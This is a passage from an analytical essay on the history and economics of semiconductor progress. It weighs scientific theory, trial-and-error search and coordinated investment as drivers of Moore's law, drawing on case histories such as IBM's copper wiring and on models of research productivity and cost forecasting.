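Researchers at 14 American universities also searched, evaluating hundreds of combinations of insulator and gate. As late as April 2007, a review in Semiconductor Digest (2007) found agreement on hafnium but not on which hafnium compound or which gate metal to use. IBM planned to keep the old order of manufacturing steps. An official of an industry research consortium told Physics Today that it would be hard to know which order was best until all the companies had reached volume production.

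### Copper wiring

Copper was the obvious choice for chip wiring on physical grounds long before anyone could use it, because it conducts better than aluminium. When IBM switched to copper, the resistance of its wires fell by 40 to 45 per cent. But IBM's *Copper interconnects* describes decades of research that failed to find a safe way of putting copper on a chip. Copper atoms can spread into the silicon and ruin the transistors. Manufacturers also made aluminium wires by covering the wafer with metal and etching away the excess, and they had no good way of doing this with copper.

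IBM's solution resembles an old method of inlaying metal. The manufacturer etches trenches into the insulator, lines them with a barrier material, fills them with copper and polishes off the excess. The trenches were difficult to fill because if copper grows equally fast on every surface, the layers growing from the two sides meet in the middle and leave a seam. If it grows faster near the top, it closes the trench over an empty space.

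Andricacos, in *Copper On-Chip Interconnections*, describes how he and his colleagues at IBM solved this. IBM at first considered several kinds of vapour deposition and a chemical plating method that needs no current. It did not seriously consider ordinary electroplating, which many people thought of as more an art than a science. The team plated its first wafers around the end of 1989. With certain additives in the solution, copper grew fastest at the bottom of the trench and filled it without a gap, which the team called superfilling. Within a few months it was clear that electroplating gave the best copper of any method they tested. Chip History's *IBM’s development of copper interconnect for ICs* credits IBM's experience with plating copper for chip packages, while its rivals focused on the vapour methods they already used in their factories.

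The explanation came later. Platers had been using additives to smooth and brighten metal since the middle of the twentieth century, as Moffat, Braun and colleagues (2022), in *Superconformal Deposition for Building 3D Circuitry*, recount. NIST, the US national measurement institute, where they work, describes that effect as long reported but poorly understood. IBM's team began building a mathematical model of superfilling in 1991, and Andricacos, Uzoh and colleagues (1998), in *Damascene copper electroplating for chip interconnections*, give the result. They assumed that the additives slow the plating, and that fewer of them reach the bottom of the trench. An existing formula for this effect could not reproduce the shapes they saw, so they replaced it with

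φ = 1 / (1 + bN^p).

N is the rate at which the additive arrives at a point on the surface, relative to a standard rate, and φ is the factor by which it reduces the speed of plating. The researchers chose b = 10 and p = 1/4, mainly to match the shapes they had observed. With these values, plating runs at about 9 per cent of full speed when N is 1, and at 50 per cent when N is 0.0001. The simulated trench then looked fairly similar to the real one, partly because they had fitted the formula to real trenches.

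IBM began mass-producing chips with electroplated copper wiring in 1998. Two years later, engineers at the equipment maker Novellus reported many experimental results but still offered two possible mechanisms for how the copper fills the trenches (Reid, Mayer and colleagues, 2000, *Factors influencing damascene feature fill using copper PVD and electroplating*). By 2004 most specialists preferred a different explanation from IBM's, in which additives that speed up plating become more concentrated at the bottom of the trench as the surface there shrinks. IBM had been mass-producing chips for several years with a process it had probably explained wrongly.

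### Why a long recipe resists prediction

Making a chip takes hundreds of steps. Suppose there are 500, and each leaves a given chip undamaged 99.9 per cent of the time. If failures are independent, 61 per cent of chips survive all 500. At 99.99 per cent per step, 95 per cent survive. So engineers have to care about errors they would hardly notice in a single step, and a theory accurate to within a few per cent may not help them find those errors.

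The steps also affect one another. Among 500 steps there are 124,750 possible pairs. Most of these don't matter, but nobody has a list of the ones that do. Deal describes one such interaction from the 1960s. When engineers gently heated transistors with aluminium gates, the metal released hydrogen from moisture in the oxide, and the hydrogen moved down to the silicon and neutralised electrical defects there. An engineer who replaced aluminium with a better gate metal could have lost this benefit without knowing it existed. In mathematical models of search, improvement also slows down when changing one component means changing many others.

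When Intel moved a process from its development factory to a production factory, its "Copy Exactly!" rule required engineers to duplicate everything that might affect the result, down to details such as the pipework. They could make an exception only if copying was impossible or a change had an overwhelming advantage. The rule suggests that the engineers didn't fully know which details mattered, since otherwise they could have copied those and adapted the rest to the new building. But it is limited evidence for the trial-and-error account, because copying a pipe is easier than finding out whether it matters. The rule might have made sense even for details that the engineers could have understood with enough effort.

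In *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* (1998), the economists Nile Hatch and David Mowery studied how factories raise their yields. Using data from several factories, they related the defects in each process to how much the factory had produced and how much work engineers had put into analysing the problems. Early in the life of a process, improvement depended on the engineers' work and did not simply follow from producing more wafers. Companies introduced new processes more successfully when they had a separate development facility close to the factory and used the same equipment in both. Even so, some of what engineers learned applied only where they had learned it, and the company lost that knowledge when the process moved to the factory. New processes also slowed learning on older ones, because they drew engineers away to fix early problems.

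The loss of knowledge in transfer fits the trial-and-error account well. The role of engineers complicates that account, because laboratories in 1970 might have gained little from twice as many test wafers without more people to study the results.

Companies also disagreed about what to build. *The Nature, Sources, and Consequences of Firm Differences in the Early History of the Semiconductor Industry* (Holbrook, Cohen and colleagues, 2000) compares Sprague Electric, Motorola, Fairchild and the company Shockley founded after leaving Bell Labs. The four pursued different technologies, largely because their founders and managers had different backgrounds and aims. They had access to much of the same published physics. If it had shown which technology would win, they would probably have made more similar choices. Shockley had designed the junction transistor on paper, but his company failed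 after putting much of its effort into a four-layer switch that was very hard to manufacture. His poor management also contributed, so the failure does not show that theoretical skill was useless in business.

### Were the trials blind?

The main objection to the trial-and-error account is that engineers used theory to design their trials and interpret the results. On this view, calling their work a blind search is a caricature. The objection is much stronger for some of the four episodes than for others.

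The case for scientific understanding is strongest for the sodium problem, which is poor evidence for blind search because Snow diagnosed it scientifically. He had just finished a doctorate on how ions move through quartz, a crystalline form of the same material as the oxide, so he was unusually well prepared to recognise moving ions as the cause. His group also measured how the charge stored in a device changed with voltage and compared the curves with theory, which let them distinguish moving ions from other kinds of charge. He needed only a few well-chosen experiments to narrow down the cause. Luck still played a part, because his first hypothesis was wrong and he used the electron beam only because platinum and tantalum have high melting points.

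The objection is about half right for the gate insulator. Intel knew in advance from theory that silicon dioxide would leak and what property a replacement needed. Partway through the work, simulations showed that vibrations in the new insulator were slowing the electrons, and predicted that a metal gate, which has hundreds of times more mobile electrons than a silicon one, would screen the vibrations out. Experiments confirmed this. Theory helped much less in choosing the insulator, the deposition method and the two metals, and those choices took years.

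The objection hardly applies to Frosch and Derick's discovery. Theory did explain why Bell Labs was working on silicon. John Moll, who led the group developing switches, had insisted on it because its band gap is larger than germanium's (1.11 electronvolts against 0.65), so a silicon switch leaks less when it is off. But nobody designed the decisive trial, and the accepted chemistry was a reason not to try it. However, the discovery took a single accident rather than a long search. If a leaky tube was enough to cause it, another laboratory would probably have made the same mistake within a few years.

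Copper plating also supports the case for trial and error, although the result did not surprise everyone. Andricacos writes that a very small group at IBM had already imagined superfilling when the company was considering other methods. But the team relied on experiments to find additives that worked, and developed its theory afterwards.

The objection is therefore right that the trials weren't blind, but most of the account still holds. An engineer with a good idea of where to look may still have to make and test hundreds of devices, and each one takes time. However, the episodes don't establish that these trials are why development took so long. The copper team knew within months that plating worked, but production was still more than eight years away. IBM spent part of that time trying to combine copper with polyimide, a plastic insulator that proved too soft for manufacturing. The company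 nearly cancelled the project in 1993 and 1994, when it was in financial trouble and was abandoning the type of transistor for which the team had developed the wiring.

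## The case that investment and coordination set the pace

On a third account of hardware progress, the pace depended on how much companies would spend on the next step and whether their suppliers were ready for it. The industry usually had ideas to work on, wherever they came from, and delays like the one that held up IBM's copper wiring were normal. This account is attractive because it explains why progress was so regular. Companies plan their budgets around a timetable, which scientific discoveries and lucky trials don't follow.

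### How a shared target synchronises suppliers

A chipmaker buys most of what it needs for a new process node, including lithography machines, light-sensitive coatings, etching tools and wafers. These come from different companies, and the chipmaker can't use a finer pattern until all of them can handle it. The historian Cyrus Mody writes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Kind of Thing Is Moore's Law?* that companies have to plan a change long before the chips that need it exist, and that they depend on one another without knowing exactly what the others are doing. Coordination became harder as chipmakers gave up long-range research. Fairchild and Intel kept their researchers close to the factory and left basic research to companies such as IBM and RCA. Other chipmakers did the same, and long-range research moved to equipment makers, universities and consortia.

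Poor timing can be expensive for suppliers, because those that finish early must wait for the last one. Suppose a new node needs five suppliers, and each will finish its part at a random time in the next four years. On average, the last one finishes after 3.3 years. The average supplier finishes after two, so it waits 1.3 years with its money spent and nothing to sell.

A published target can shorten that wait. If everyone knows what line width chipmakers will want in which year, the company that makes the coating can start work without knowing how far along the lens maker is. A supplier running late can hire more people, and one running early can save its money. Expectations then keep the target in place. According to Mody, executives feel they have to keep up because they believe their partners and competitors will.

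The method sometimes failed. Semiconductor Digest reports that lithography machines using 193 nm light were ready well before the coatings they needed, so chipmakers had to buy expensive masks to print the next generation on time with their older 248 nm machines. Wafer equipment makers nearly went bankrupt preparing for 300 mm wafers. So a target did not guarantee that everyone would be ready together, but chipmakers were willing to pay a lot to meet it.

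### From a graph at Fairchild to an industry roadmap

Moore's 1965 graph relied partly on inside information. Its last point was a chip with about 60 components that Fairchild had not yet released, as he recalls in *Moore's Law at 40* (Moore, 2006). He wanted to persuade readers that integrated circuits, then bought mainly by the military, would become cheap. *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (Lécuyer, 2020) argues that Moore designed the law to drive innovation, sell chips and beat competitors. Intel, which Moore co-founded, could keep up with the law only if other companies developed the materials and machines, so he and his closest associates promoted it throughout the industry.

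Moore recalled his forecast having less influence. He told the management scholar Ethan Mollick that in 1975 he didn't think anybody was planning a business around it. He also wrote that the industry did not analyse its pace at first, and deliberately tried to continue the pattern only after recognising it. Lécuyer's account and Moore's are compatible if the graph became a target gradually, some time after 1975.

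Mollick (2006) thinks that Japanese competition did much to force chip companies to keep up with the pace of Moore's law. From 1976 to 1979, the Japanese government and five electronics companies ran a joint research programme on chip manufacturing, with about $250 million from the government. The next big product was a memory chip holding 64 kilobits. American companies tried to get ahead by building it with techniques intended for the following generation, but ran into delays. The Japanese companies improved their existing 16-kilobit designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Mollick argues that in the past, the American delays would have postponed the whole generation and slowed Moore's law. This time, the late companies lost their customers, and by 1983 Japanese manufacturers had three-quarters of the world market for this type of memory.

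Companies could therefore lose by moving too fast as well as too slowly. A manufacturer that was late had to sell at prices that had already fallen, while its competitors were producing in volume at lower cost. A manufacturer that tried too many new techniques at once was likely to be late.

American chipmakers responded by forming Sematech, a research consortium with Robert Noyce as its first chief executive. The National Academies describe its early years as unsettled, but it increasingly focused on improving the equipment and materials that members bought from suppliers. It admitted only American companies and turned away the Japanese manufacturer NEC in 1988. In 1994 the Semiconductor Industry Association published a national technology roadmap, which Semiconductor Digest calls an "industry standard Moore's Law". The roadmap extrapolated existing trends to 2010 and became international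 in 1999. By then it set benchmarks for nearly every part of the manufacturing process, although the industry did not always meet its dates.

Schaller (1996) noted that people increasingly treated Moore's law as a "controlling variable", and that some called it a self-fulfilling prophecy. Carver Mead of Caltech, whom Moore credits with naming the law, said the law was really about human belief, because people who believe in something put their energy into making it happen.

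The best evidence for this is that chipmakers sped up. They used to introduce a new generation of technology about every three years. Moore writes that once they recognised this pattern, they moved to a two-year cycle to get ahead of one another, so awareness of the trend accelerated it. His explanation is plausible, but he was a participant, and his company gained from the reputation of Moore's law.

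Publishing a trend was not enough to make it continue. In 1975 Moore also observed that wafers had been growing about as fast as chips, and said they could be expected to keep growing. A colleague later worked out that this implied a wafer 57 inches across by 2000. The industry had not organised itself around that forecast, and the largest wafers in use in the mid-2000s were about 12 inches across.

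### Brock and Kelly on where the rate comes from

The historian David Brock compares Moore's law to an act of Congress. He thinks the industry's leading institutions in effect "legislated" the pace because they needed a way to coordinate, and that the law would stop holding if they stopped working at it. Kevin Kelly, a former editor of *Wired*, thinks the materials of microelectronics determine the rate, so people can do little to speed it up and perhaps not much to slow it down. Mody, who sets out both positions, is closer to Brock. He compares Moore's law to the laws of economics, which depend on how scarce or difficult things are but also on how people behave.

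The move from three-year to two-year generations weakens Kelly's argument, since it suggests that companies could change the rate by trying harder. Brock's explanation doesn't fit the early period. The price of computation was already falling steeply in the 1940s, before there was an industry that could have agreed to start the trend. Components per chip then doubled every year from 1959 to 1975, when, by Moore's account, nobody was planning around his forecast. Brock's explanation works better for the period after about 1980, when companies were trying to keep an existing rate going.

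Some of the regularity also comes from how people drew the graph. Mollick shows that Moore's law changed its meaning several times, from the number of components on a chip that gave the lowest cost per component to the density of memory and then the speed of processors. Moore's 1975 graph has no chips from 1965 to 1968, because he could not find products that came close to what factories could make. Noyce reprinted it in two widely read articles in 1977 without explaining the gap, which made the growth look smoother than it had been. But Mollick's own data on 43 memory chips from the late 1970s to the mid-1990s show a fairly steady trend, with density doubling about every 26 months.

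### Eighteen times as many researchers

If companies bought the steady rate, their spending should show it. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, estimate that doubling the density of chips takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. They start from a definition:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers.

For chips, Bloom and colleagues set the growth rate at a constant 35 per cent a year in logarithmic terms, which is a doubling every two years. In their 2017 working paper, they counted researchers by dividing the R&D spending of 30 chip companies and 11 equipment makers by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. The result is the number of people the money could have hired at that income, although companies spent some of it on equipment and materials.

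This number rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Since 18^(1/43) is about 1.07, research effort grew by about 7 per cent a year. The growth rate of chip density stayed the same, so research productivity must have fallen 18-fold, or by 6.8 per cent a year in logarithmic terms, halving about every ten years. At the productivity of 2014, the researchers of 1971 would have achieved growth of only 1.9 per cent a year, which means a doubling every 36 years. (With so few researchers, though, the industry would not have advanced so far, and easier improvements would still have been available.)

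The size of the fall depends on which research counts:

| R&D included | Fall in research productivity, 1971–2014 | Annual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted by each company's share of semiconductor patents | 8-fold | 4.8% |
| Baseline | 18-fold | 6.8% |
| Broad measure, with less weight on conglomerates | 26-fold | 7.6% |
| Intel only | 347-fold | 13.6% |

The Intel figure is a poor guide to the difficulty of research. Intel was a young company in 1971, with 0.4 per cent of the industry's R&D, so its own growth accounts for much of the increase. The other three estimates all show a large fall in productivity, but they differ by a factor of three.

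Duplicated work could make the fall smaller. If competing companies solve the same problem separately, twice as many researchers produce less than twice as many useful ideas. Bloom and colleagues allow for this by raising the number of researchers to a power below one. With a power of 3/4, the 18-fold rise in researchers becomes about 9-fold, and with 1/2 it becomes about 4-fold.

Measured research productivity depends on what counts as an idea. Bloom and colleagues define ideas so that a constant flow of them produces constant percentage growth, and they concede that a more accurate title for their paper would ask whether exponential growth is getting harder to achieve. If an idea instead added a fixed number of transistors to a chip, research productivity would have risen enormously, because transistor counts grew about three-million-fold while research effort grew 18-fold. The percentage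 definition is the right one for explaining Moore's law, but a decline by that measure does not mean that researchers were achieving less in every sense.

The blog Nintil points out that the study takes the usual rate of progress as given and calculates what it cost. That figure is what companies spent, which may be more than the progress required. Moore reports that the industry's revenue grew about a hundredfold during Intel's existence. Companies with growing sales can afford larger laboratories, so some of the extra research may have been a result of progress as well as a cause. The study therefore makes a strong case that effort and progress grew together, but a weaker one that each doubling needed all of that effort.

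### What rising effort means for the other two accounts

Both other accounts can explain why research became less productive. If theory led, physicists would have used the simple predictions first, and later ones would have required harder physics and more specialists. If trial and error led, engineers would have found the easy improvements first, and later ones would have taken more test wafers, especially as the number of manufacturing steps grew. In either case, an industry that raised its effort by 7 per cent a year could have kept the growth rate constant, so the constant rate doesn't show whether theory or trial and error led.

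So the straight line on the graph is not by itself evidence for either account. The spending figures could help decide between them if someone separated salaries from the cost of test wafers and equipment. If the share spent on wafers and equipment were rising, that would suggest that trials were becoming the bottleneck. But Bloom and colleagues convert all R&D spending into an equivalent number of researchers, so their figures don't show this split.

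### Where money did not buy a doubling

Spending and coordination alone cannot explain the pace of improvement in chips, because other well-funded fields did not improve at a similar rate. Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort in the whole American economy rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the 2000s, while productivity growth nearly halved. That was a larger rise in effort than in chips, though over a longer period. They also found that research productivity in cancer and heart disease fell by about 5 per cent a year, not very different from the rate in chips. But if the cancer death rate had halved every two years from 1971, it would have been about three million times lower by 2014, and decades of generous research funding have achieved nothing close to that. The difference must lie in which improvements were available to find. Medicine has no equivalent to shrinking transistors,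 which chipmakers could do many times because small transistors work much like large ones and are cheaper.

Clock speeds levelled off because of heat, even though the chip industry had a roadmap and was spending more on research than ever. A defender of the investment account could point out that cancer researchers never had a shared timetable like the chip industry's, but that does not explain why clock speeds levelled off.

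Intel's charge-coupled memory, the type on which Moore based his 1975 forecast, is an earlier example. Intel had a 32-kilobit chip nearly ready for production and was developing 64- and 256-kilobit versions. It abandoned these memories after the first product because it found that alpha particles, a form of radiation from the chip's packaging, could wipe out several bits at a time. The doubling time lengthened to two years almost immediately, instead of around 1980 as Moore had forecast. The two-year rate that companies later worked hard to maintain thus resulted partly from how little empty space remained on a chip and from a radiation problem that Intel's spending had not prevented.

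## Whether random search can produce a steady exponential

Trial and error can produce improvement as regular as Moore's law only under certain conditions. If nobody can tell which trial will work, chips might stop improving for years and then leap ahead. Kurzweil argues that a process can be predictable overall even when its individual steps are not. Several researchers have worked out when this is true, using models in which people search without knowing anything about where to look.

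### The best of many random draws

In 1936 Theodore Wright found that each time the total number of aeroplanes built to a given design doubled, the cost of building one fell by a fixed percentage. This is called an experience curve, or Wright's law. McNerney, Farmer and colleagues (2009), in *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement*, give 20 per cent as a typical fall. At that rate, the 200th unit costs 80 per cent as much as the 100th, and the 400th costs 64 per cent as much. Cost is proportional to N^(−α), where N is the number made so far and α is about 0.32 for a 20 per cent fall.

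Muth (1986), in *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function*, derived this kind of curve from random search within a fixed population of possible methods. Suppose a factory tries methods at random and keeps the cheapest it has found, and that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the current method costs c, the chance that the next one is cheaper is also c, and a cheaper one costs c/2 on average. The expected saving from one more attempt is therefore c × c/2. That is 0.125 when the cost is 0.5, but only 0.005 when the cost is down to 0.1. The average cost after t attempts is exactly

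1 / (1 + t),

so it takes 9 attempts to reach 0.1 and 99 to reach 0.01.

Muth's theory also explains why cost reductions often start slowly, arrive irregularly and eventually stop. An eventual stop makes sense for a single aeroplane design, which is what Wright studied. It is harder to reconcile a stop with the record for chips, where Moore compared a series of new designs and improvement continued for half a century.

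### When one change affects other components

The factory in Muth's model looks for one thing at a time, but the steps of a chip recipe affect one another. McNerney and colleagues allow for this. In their model, a technology has n components, which can be parts of a product or steps in a process. Each component has its own cost, and the total cost is the sum. Changing one component changes the costs of d components, including its own, and they call d the connectivity.

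In each attempt at improvement, the model picks a component at random and draws new random costs for all d components that depend on it. If the new costs add up to less than the old ones, the model accepts all of them, even if some individual components become more expensive. Otherwise it rejects them all.

The number γ (gamma) measures how hard it is to improve a single component. The chance that a random new version costs less than c is proportional to c^γ. Halving a component's cost therefore halves the chance that the next version will be cheaper if γ is 1, and cuts it to a quarter if γ is 2.

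A group of d components gets cheaper only if their new costs are low together, and the chance of that is proportional to c^(γd). When an attempt does succeed, the average saving is proportional to c. Multiplying the two gives the average rate at which cost falls with the number of attempts t:

dc/dt ≈ −K c^(γd + 1),

where K is a constant. After many attempts, the solution is

c ∝ t^(−1/(γd)).

If γ is 1 and d is 3, halving the cost takes eight times as many attempts in total, because the chance that an attempt succeeds falls by a factor of 2³. Doubling the total number of attempts reduces the cost by 21 per cent, which is close to the reduction on a typical experience curve.

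The number of components does not affect the exponent. A technology with more components improves slowly for longer at the start, but then improves at the same rate. A recipe of 500 steps therefore isn't a problem in itself. But if every step affected all the others, d would be 500, and doubling the attempts would reduce the cost by only 0.14 per cent. Chipmakers must have kept most of their steps fairly independent of one another, or blind search would have achieved almost nothing.

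In real designs, some components affect more of the others than some do. A component can improve when someone changes it directly or changes another component that affects it. Of these changes, the one that involves the fewest components is the most likely to improve it. The component for which even this change is least likely to work eventually determines how fast the whole design improves. McNerney and colleagues simulated designs with seven components. When four of them were tied for slowest to improve, the total cost fell smoothly. When one was much slower than the rest, the cost stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. The search was equally random in both cases, so a smooth curve is not evidence of foresight.

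### From attempts to years

The result so far relates cost to the number of attempts, but Moore's law describes improvement over years. If people make the same number of attempts every year and γd is 3, the cost halves between year 1 and year 8, again by year 64, and again by year 512. On a graph of cost against time with a logarithmic cost axis, the line keeps getting flatter.

Sahal pointed out in 1979 how a power law could become an exponential in time. He was writing about cumulative production, but the same step works for attempts. If the total number of attempts N grows as e^(gt), then

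c ∝ N^(−α) = e^(−αgt).

Suppose attempts double every year, with γ = 1 and d = 3. The cost is then multiplied by 2^(−1/3), or about 0.79, each year, which is a fall of about 21 per cent a year and a halving every three years. So random search can produce a steady exponential as long as attempts keep growing exponentially.

### Whether attempts grew fast enough

The table shows how fast the number of attempts would have to grow to halve costs every two years, and the total growth over the 43 years from 1971 to 2014.

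| γd | Rise in attempts for each halving of cost | Growth in attempts per year | Rise over 43 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.15-fold | 7% | 20-fold |
| 1 | 2-fold | 41% | 3 million-fold |
| 3 | 8-fold | 183% | 26 billion billion-fold |

Research staff grew by about 7 per cent a year over this period. If attempts grew at the same rate, γd would have to be about 0.2. Since d is at least 1, γ would have to be 0.2 or less, which would make good results very common. With γ at 0.2, a random version would have a chance of 0.001^0.2, or about one in four, of costing less than a thousandth as much as the starting version. That is hard to believe given Intel's search for a gate insulator.

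Attempts may have grown faster than staff, but in Muth's simplest case, where γd is 1, they would have had to rise three-million-fold while staff rose 18-fold. An engineer who ran ten trials a year in 1971 would have needed a successor who ran about 1.6 million a year in 2014. Better equipment made trials quicker, but surely not by that much, because a wafer takes weeks to make.

The answer depends on what counts as an attempt. Most studies of experience curves count units produced, which works badly for transistors. Suppose a factory makes the same number of wafers every year at the same cost, and physicists tell it how to fit twice as many transistors on each wafer every two years. Its output of transistors doubles every two years, and the cost of each one halves. This produces a perfect experience curve, even though the factory has learned nothing from making transistors. Denser wafers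 both raised output and lowered cost, but the curve looks the same as if higher output had lowered the cost.

Wafers are a better count, because testing a new recipe takes at least one wafer. But most wafers in a factory repeat a recipe that already works, so experimental wafers would probably be the best count. McNerney and colleagues list the usual substitutes as cumulative production, investment, installed capacity, R&D spending and even time, and say the choice between them is a matter of serious debate.

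More likely, the model is wrong about the search itself. McNerney and colleagues say that an intelligent designer, who knows some science and remembers earlier designs, should do better than random draws. They also suggest letting each attempt start from the current design, which makes a large difference. Suppose one attempt in ten works, and each success cuts the current cost by 1 per cent. Halving the cost then takes 69 successes, or about 690 attempts, however low the cost already is, so a constant number of attempts per year is enough to make it fall exponentially.

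The record is much closer to this second model than to the first. Staff grew at 7 per cent a year and density doubled every two years, so each doubling took only about a seventh more effort than the one before. With γd at 3, it would have taken eight times as much. Improvements became harder to find, but slowly, as if each generation of chips had opened up nearly as many opportunities as the last. Dennard's rules give a physical reason for that, because engineers could apply them again to each new generation. Theory can therefore explain why there were always more improvements to find, even if engineers found most of them by trial and error.

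### Adding new ideas to the search

Economists have used similar models to study growth. In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change* (1997), Kortum sought to explain why American research kept growing without a rise in productivity growth. Researchers in his model sample from probability distributions, as Muth's factory does. According to Jones's *Recipes and Economic Growth* (2023), Kortum argued that steady growth required a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of beating a given performance falls only as a power of that performance. McNerney and colleagues make the same assumption about cost, if performance is defined as one divided by cost.

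Jones shows that distributions with much thinner tails can also produce steady exponential growth if new ideas are combinations of old ones. In an exponential distribution, for example, the best of M draws rises only with the logarithm of M. But n old ideas can be combined in about 2^n ways, and the logarithm of 2^n is proportional to n. The value of the best combination therefore grows exponentially if the number of old ideas does.

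Basnet and Magee (2016), in *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory*, also use combinations, and they give science a specific role. They object that in models like Muth's, the population of possibilities is fixed and science never adds to it. Their own model starts with a stock of basic ideas, each of which puts some natural effect to use. At each step, inventors try to combine ideas in pairs, making half as many attempts as there are ideas. If each attempt succeeds with probability P, the stock grows at a logarithmic rate of

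K = ln(1 + P/2).

With P at 0.25, K is 0.118, or about 12 per cent per step.

This would continue forever if inventors could keep combining an idea with itself. Basnet and Magee think that is unrealistic, so they allow each basic idea only once in any combination. Ten basic ideas then make at most 2^10 − 1, or 1,023, combinations, and growth slows and stops. It restarts when science adds a new basic idea, which happens whenever scientific understanding has grown by a certain ratio since the last one. Scientists, in turn, get the instruments they need from technology.

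Science matters more when the starting stock of basic ideas is small. With five basic ideas at the start, the stock grew by about 12 per cent a step when a new basic idea arrived each time understanding rose 1.5-fold. When understanding had to rise fivefold, growth dropped to 4 per cent and repeatedly stopped. With 20 basic ideas, growth was close to 12 per cent in every case, because inventors could not use up the million possible combinations during the simulation. In this model, science prevents stagnation, but growth is fast because inventors try combinations whose results nobody knows beforehand.

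For the rate of improvement of a particular technology, Basnet and Magee derive

rate = K × A/d.

Here d is McNerney and colleagues' connectivity, and 1/d is their exponent with γ set to 1. Multiplying 1/d by K repeats Sahal's step, with ideas in place of units produced. A is new and measures how strongly performance depends on a dimension of the design. It is 3 for chips, because computations per second in a given volume rise with the inverse cube of feature size, and 1 or less for combustion engines. Integrated circuits have improved about seven times as fast as combustion engines, so geometry could account for a good part of the difference. Basnet and Magee accept that two technologies are not a proper test and ask for at least ten.

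Geometry also slightly reduces the problem of the missing attempts. A transistor's cost depends mostly on its area, which scales with the square of its linear dimensions, so A is 2 here. The γd needed to match the growth in staff then rises from 0.2 to about 0.4, but that value still makes good results far too common.

Basnet and Magee conclude that the level of effort in a technology does not affect how fast it improves. They rely on an earlier study by Benson and Magee, which compared 28 technologies and found no correlation between the rate of improvement and the number of patents. On this view, every technology draws on the same growing stock of ideas. Total effort still has to grow, because Basnet and Magee assume in their model that every idea gets a new trial at every step. They say that growth would stop if the number of attempts did not increase.

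The claim about effort is weaker than it sounds, because a comparison between fields doesn't show what would have happened if chipmakers had closed half their laboratories, and the number of patents measures results as well as effort. The model also proves less than its fit might suggest. With K at 0.118, A at 3 and d at 1, the rate is 35 per cent a year, or a doubling every two years. But Basnet and Magee chose P partly to keep the simulation manageable, so the match is a coincidence. They also built the role of science into the simulation because historians had described it, rather than discovering it there, and they say that the details of the exchange are not testable.

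### How well trends forecast costs

Other technologies besides chips have regular cost trends. Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected between 10 and 39 years of cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy, computer hardware and beer. For each past year, they fitted several formulas to the data available by then and compared the resulting forecasts with later costs. In Wright's law, cost depends on cumulative production. In a generalised Moore's law, it depends only on time. In Goddard's formula, it depends on annual production, so costs fall only through economies of scale.

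Wright's law gave the best forecasts, but those from Moore's law were almost as good. The square root of the logarithmic error grew linearly, at a typical rate of 2.5 per cent a year. Nagy and colleagues used solar data up to 2009 to forecast a price of 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with an expected range of 3 to 12 cents, and 2 cents in 2030, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents.

The two laws performed so similarly because production grew roughly exponentially in almost every case. Nagy and colleagues checked Sahal's step directly by dividing the rate at which each technology's cost fell by the rate at which its production grew, which should give the exponent in Wright's law. The results closely matched the measured exponents. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) reports that when one law makes a large error, the other usually makes a similar error in the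 same direction. When production and cost both change exponentially, the data give little evidence about whether production drives down cost or cost simply falls with time.

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treat the trend itself as a random process. Each year the logarithm of cost changes by a fixed amount plus a random shock, and the shocks accumulate. They started with 66 technologies, kept the 53 that were clearly improving, and made more than 6,000 forecasts of up to 20 years ahead. These are some of their estimates, in logarithmic terms:

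| Technology | Average fall in cost per year | Typical yearly deviation | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 84% | 83% | 0.8 years |
| Hard disks | 58% | 32% | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | 50% | 24% | 1.4 years |
| Memory chips (DRAM) | 45% | 38% | 1.5 years |
| Solar modules | 10% | 15% | 7 years |
| Beer (Japan) | 3% | 5% | 23 years |

Transistor costs fell unevenly from year to year, with a typical deviation of about half the average yearly fall. But independent shocks partly cancel out. Over 25 years, the trend adds up to 25 times the average yearly fall, while the shocks add up to only about five times the typical yearly deviation, because their total grows with the square root of the number of years. The total deviation is then about a tenth of the total fall, so the line looks straight on a chart that spans several factors of a thousand.

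Forecasts still become less certain over longer horizons. Farmer and Lafond found that a bad year tends to follow a bad year, which makes the errors larger than independent shocks would. For the transistor figures, their formula gives a 150-fold fall in cost over ten years, with about a two-in-three chance that the true figure lies between 50-fold and 470-fold. That range is narrow enough to plan a product line but too wide to choose a factory's output. Beyond about 11 years, progress also tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though they had less data for those horizons.

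### What a regular curve shows about its cause

Farmer and Lafond made these successful forecasts "with no direct information about the underlying technology-specific stories". If the same random process describes transistors, whose makers had Dennard's rules, and beer, whose makers had nothing similar, a good fit is not evidence for either scientific understanding or trial and error.

The size of the deviations is probably weak evidence of how engineers found improvements, even though McNerney and colleagues' model links erratic progress to a single bottleneck. Across the 53 technologies, those that improved faster tended to have larger deviations. Farmer and Lafond's fitted line predicts deviations of about 40 per cent for a technology improving as fast as the transistor, but the transistor's were 24 per cent, which is unusually steady. Memory chips were not unusually steady, with deviations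 of 38 per cent. The two products share much of their manufacturing technology, so the difference probably has more to do with how companies priced them or how the data were compiled than with engineers' methods.

A steady exponential can rule out some explanations when effort is measured separately. Blind search in a fixed population, with a constant number of attempts, would have produced improvement that slowed over time. Even if attempts had grown as fast as research staff, blind search would have been far too slow for any reasonable value of γd. Either the engineers knew where to look, or new possibilities kept appearing close to the designs they already had, or both. Trial and error could still have played a large part, as long as it was not blind.

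Better evidence would come from a technology whose production or research fell sharply for several years. If its cost kept falling at the old rate, neither the volume of production nor the number of attempts could have determined that rate. Nagy and colleagues' data contain few such cases, because annual production rarely fell by much. Chips are especially unlikely to provide one, since for most of their history the industry made more of them every year and hired more people to improve them.

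## What patents, papers and past forecasts show about the role of science

The search models suggest that chip engineers were not searching blindly, but they don't show whether science guided them. Researchers can investigate this by tracing each important step in finished technologies back to its source. Two American agencies funded such studies in the 1960s, and the results were almost opposite.

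### Project Hindsight

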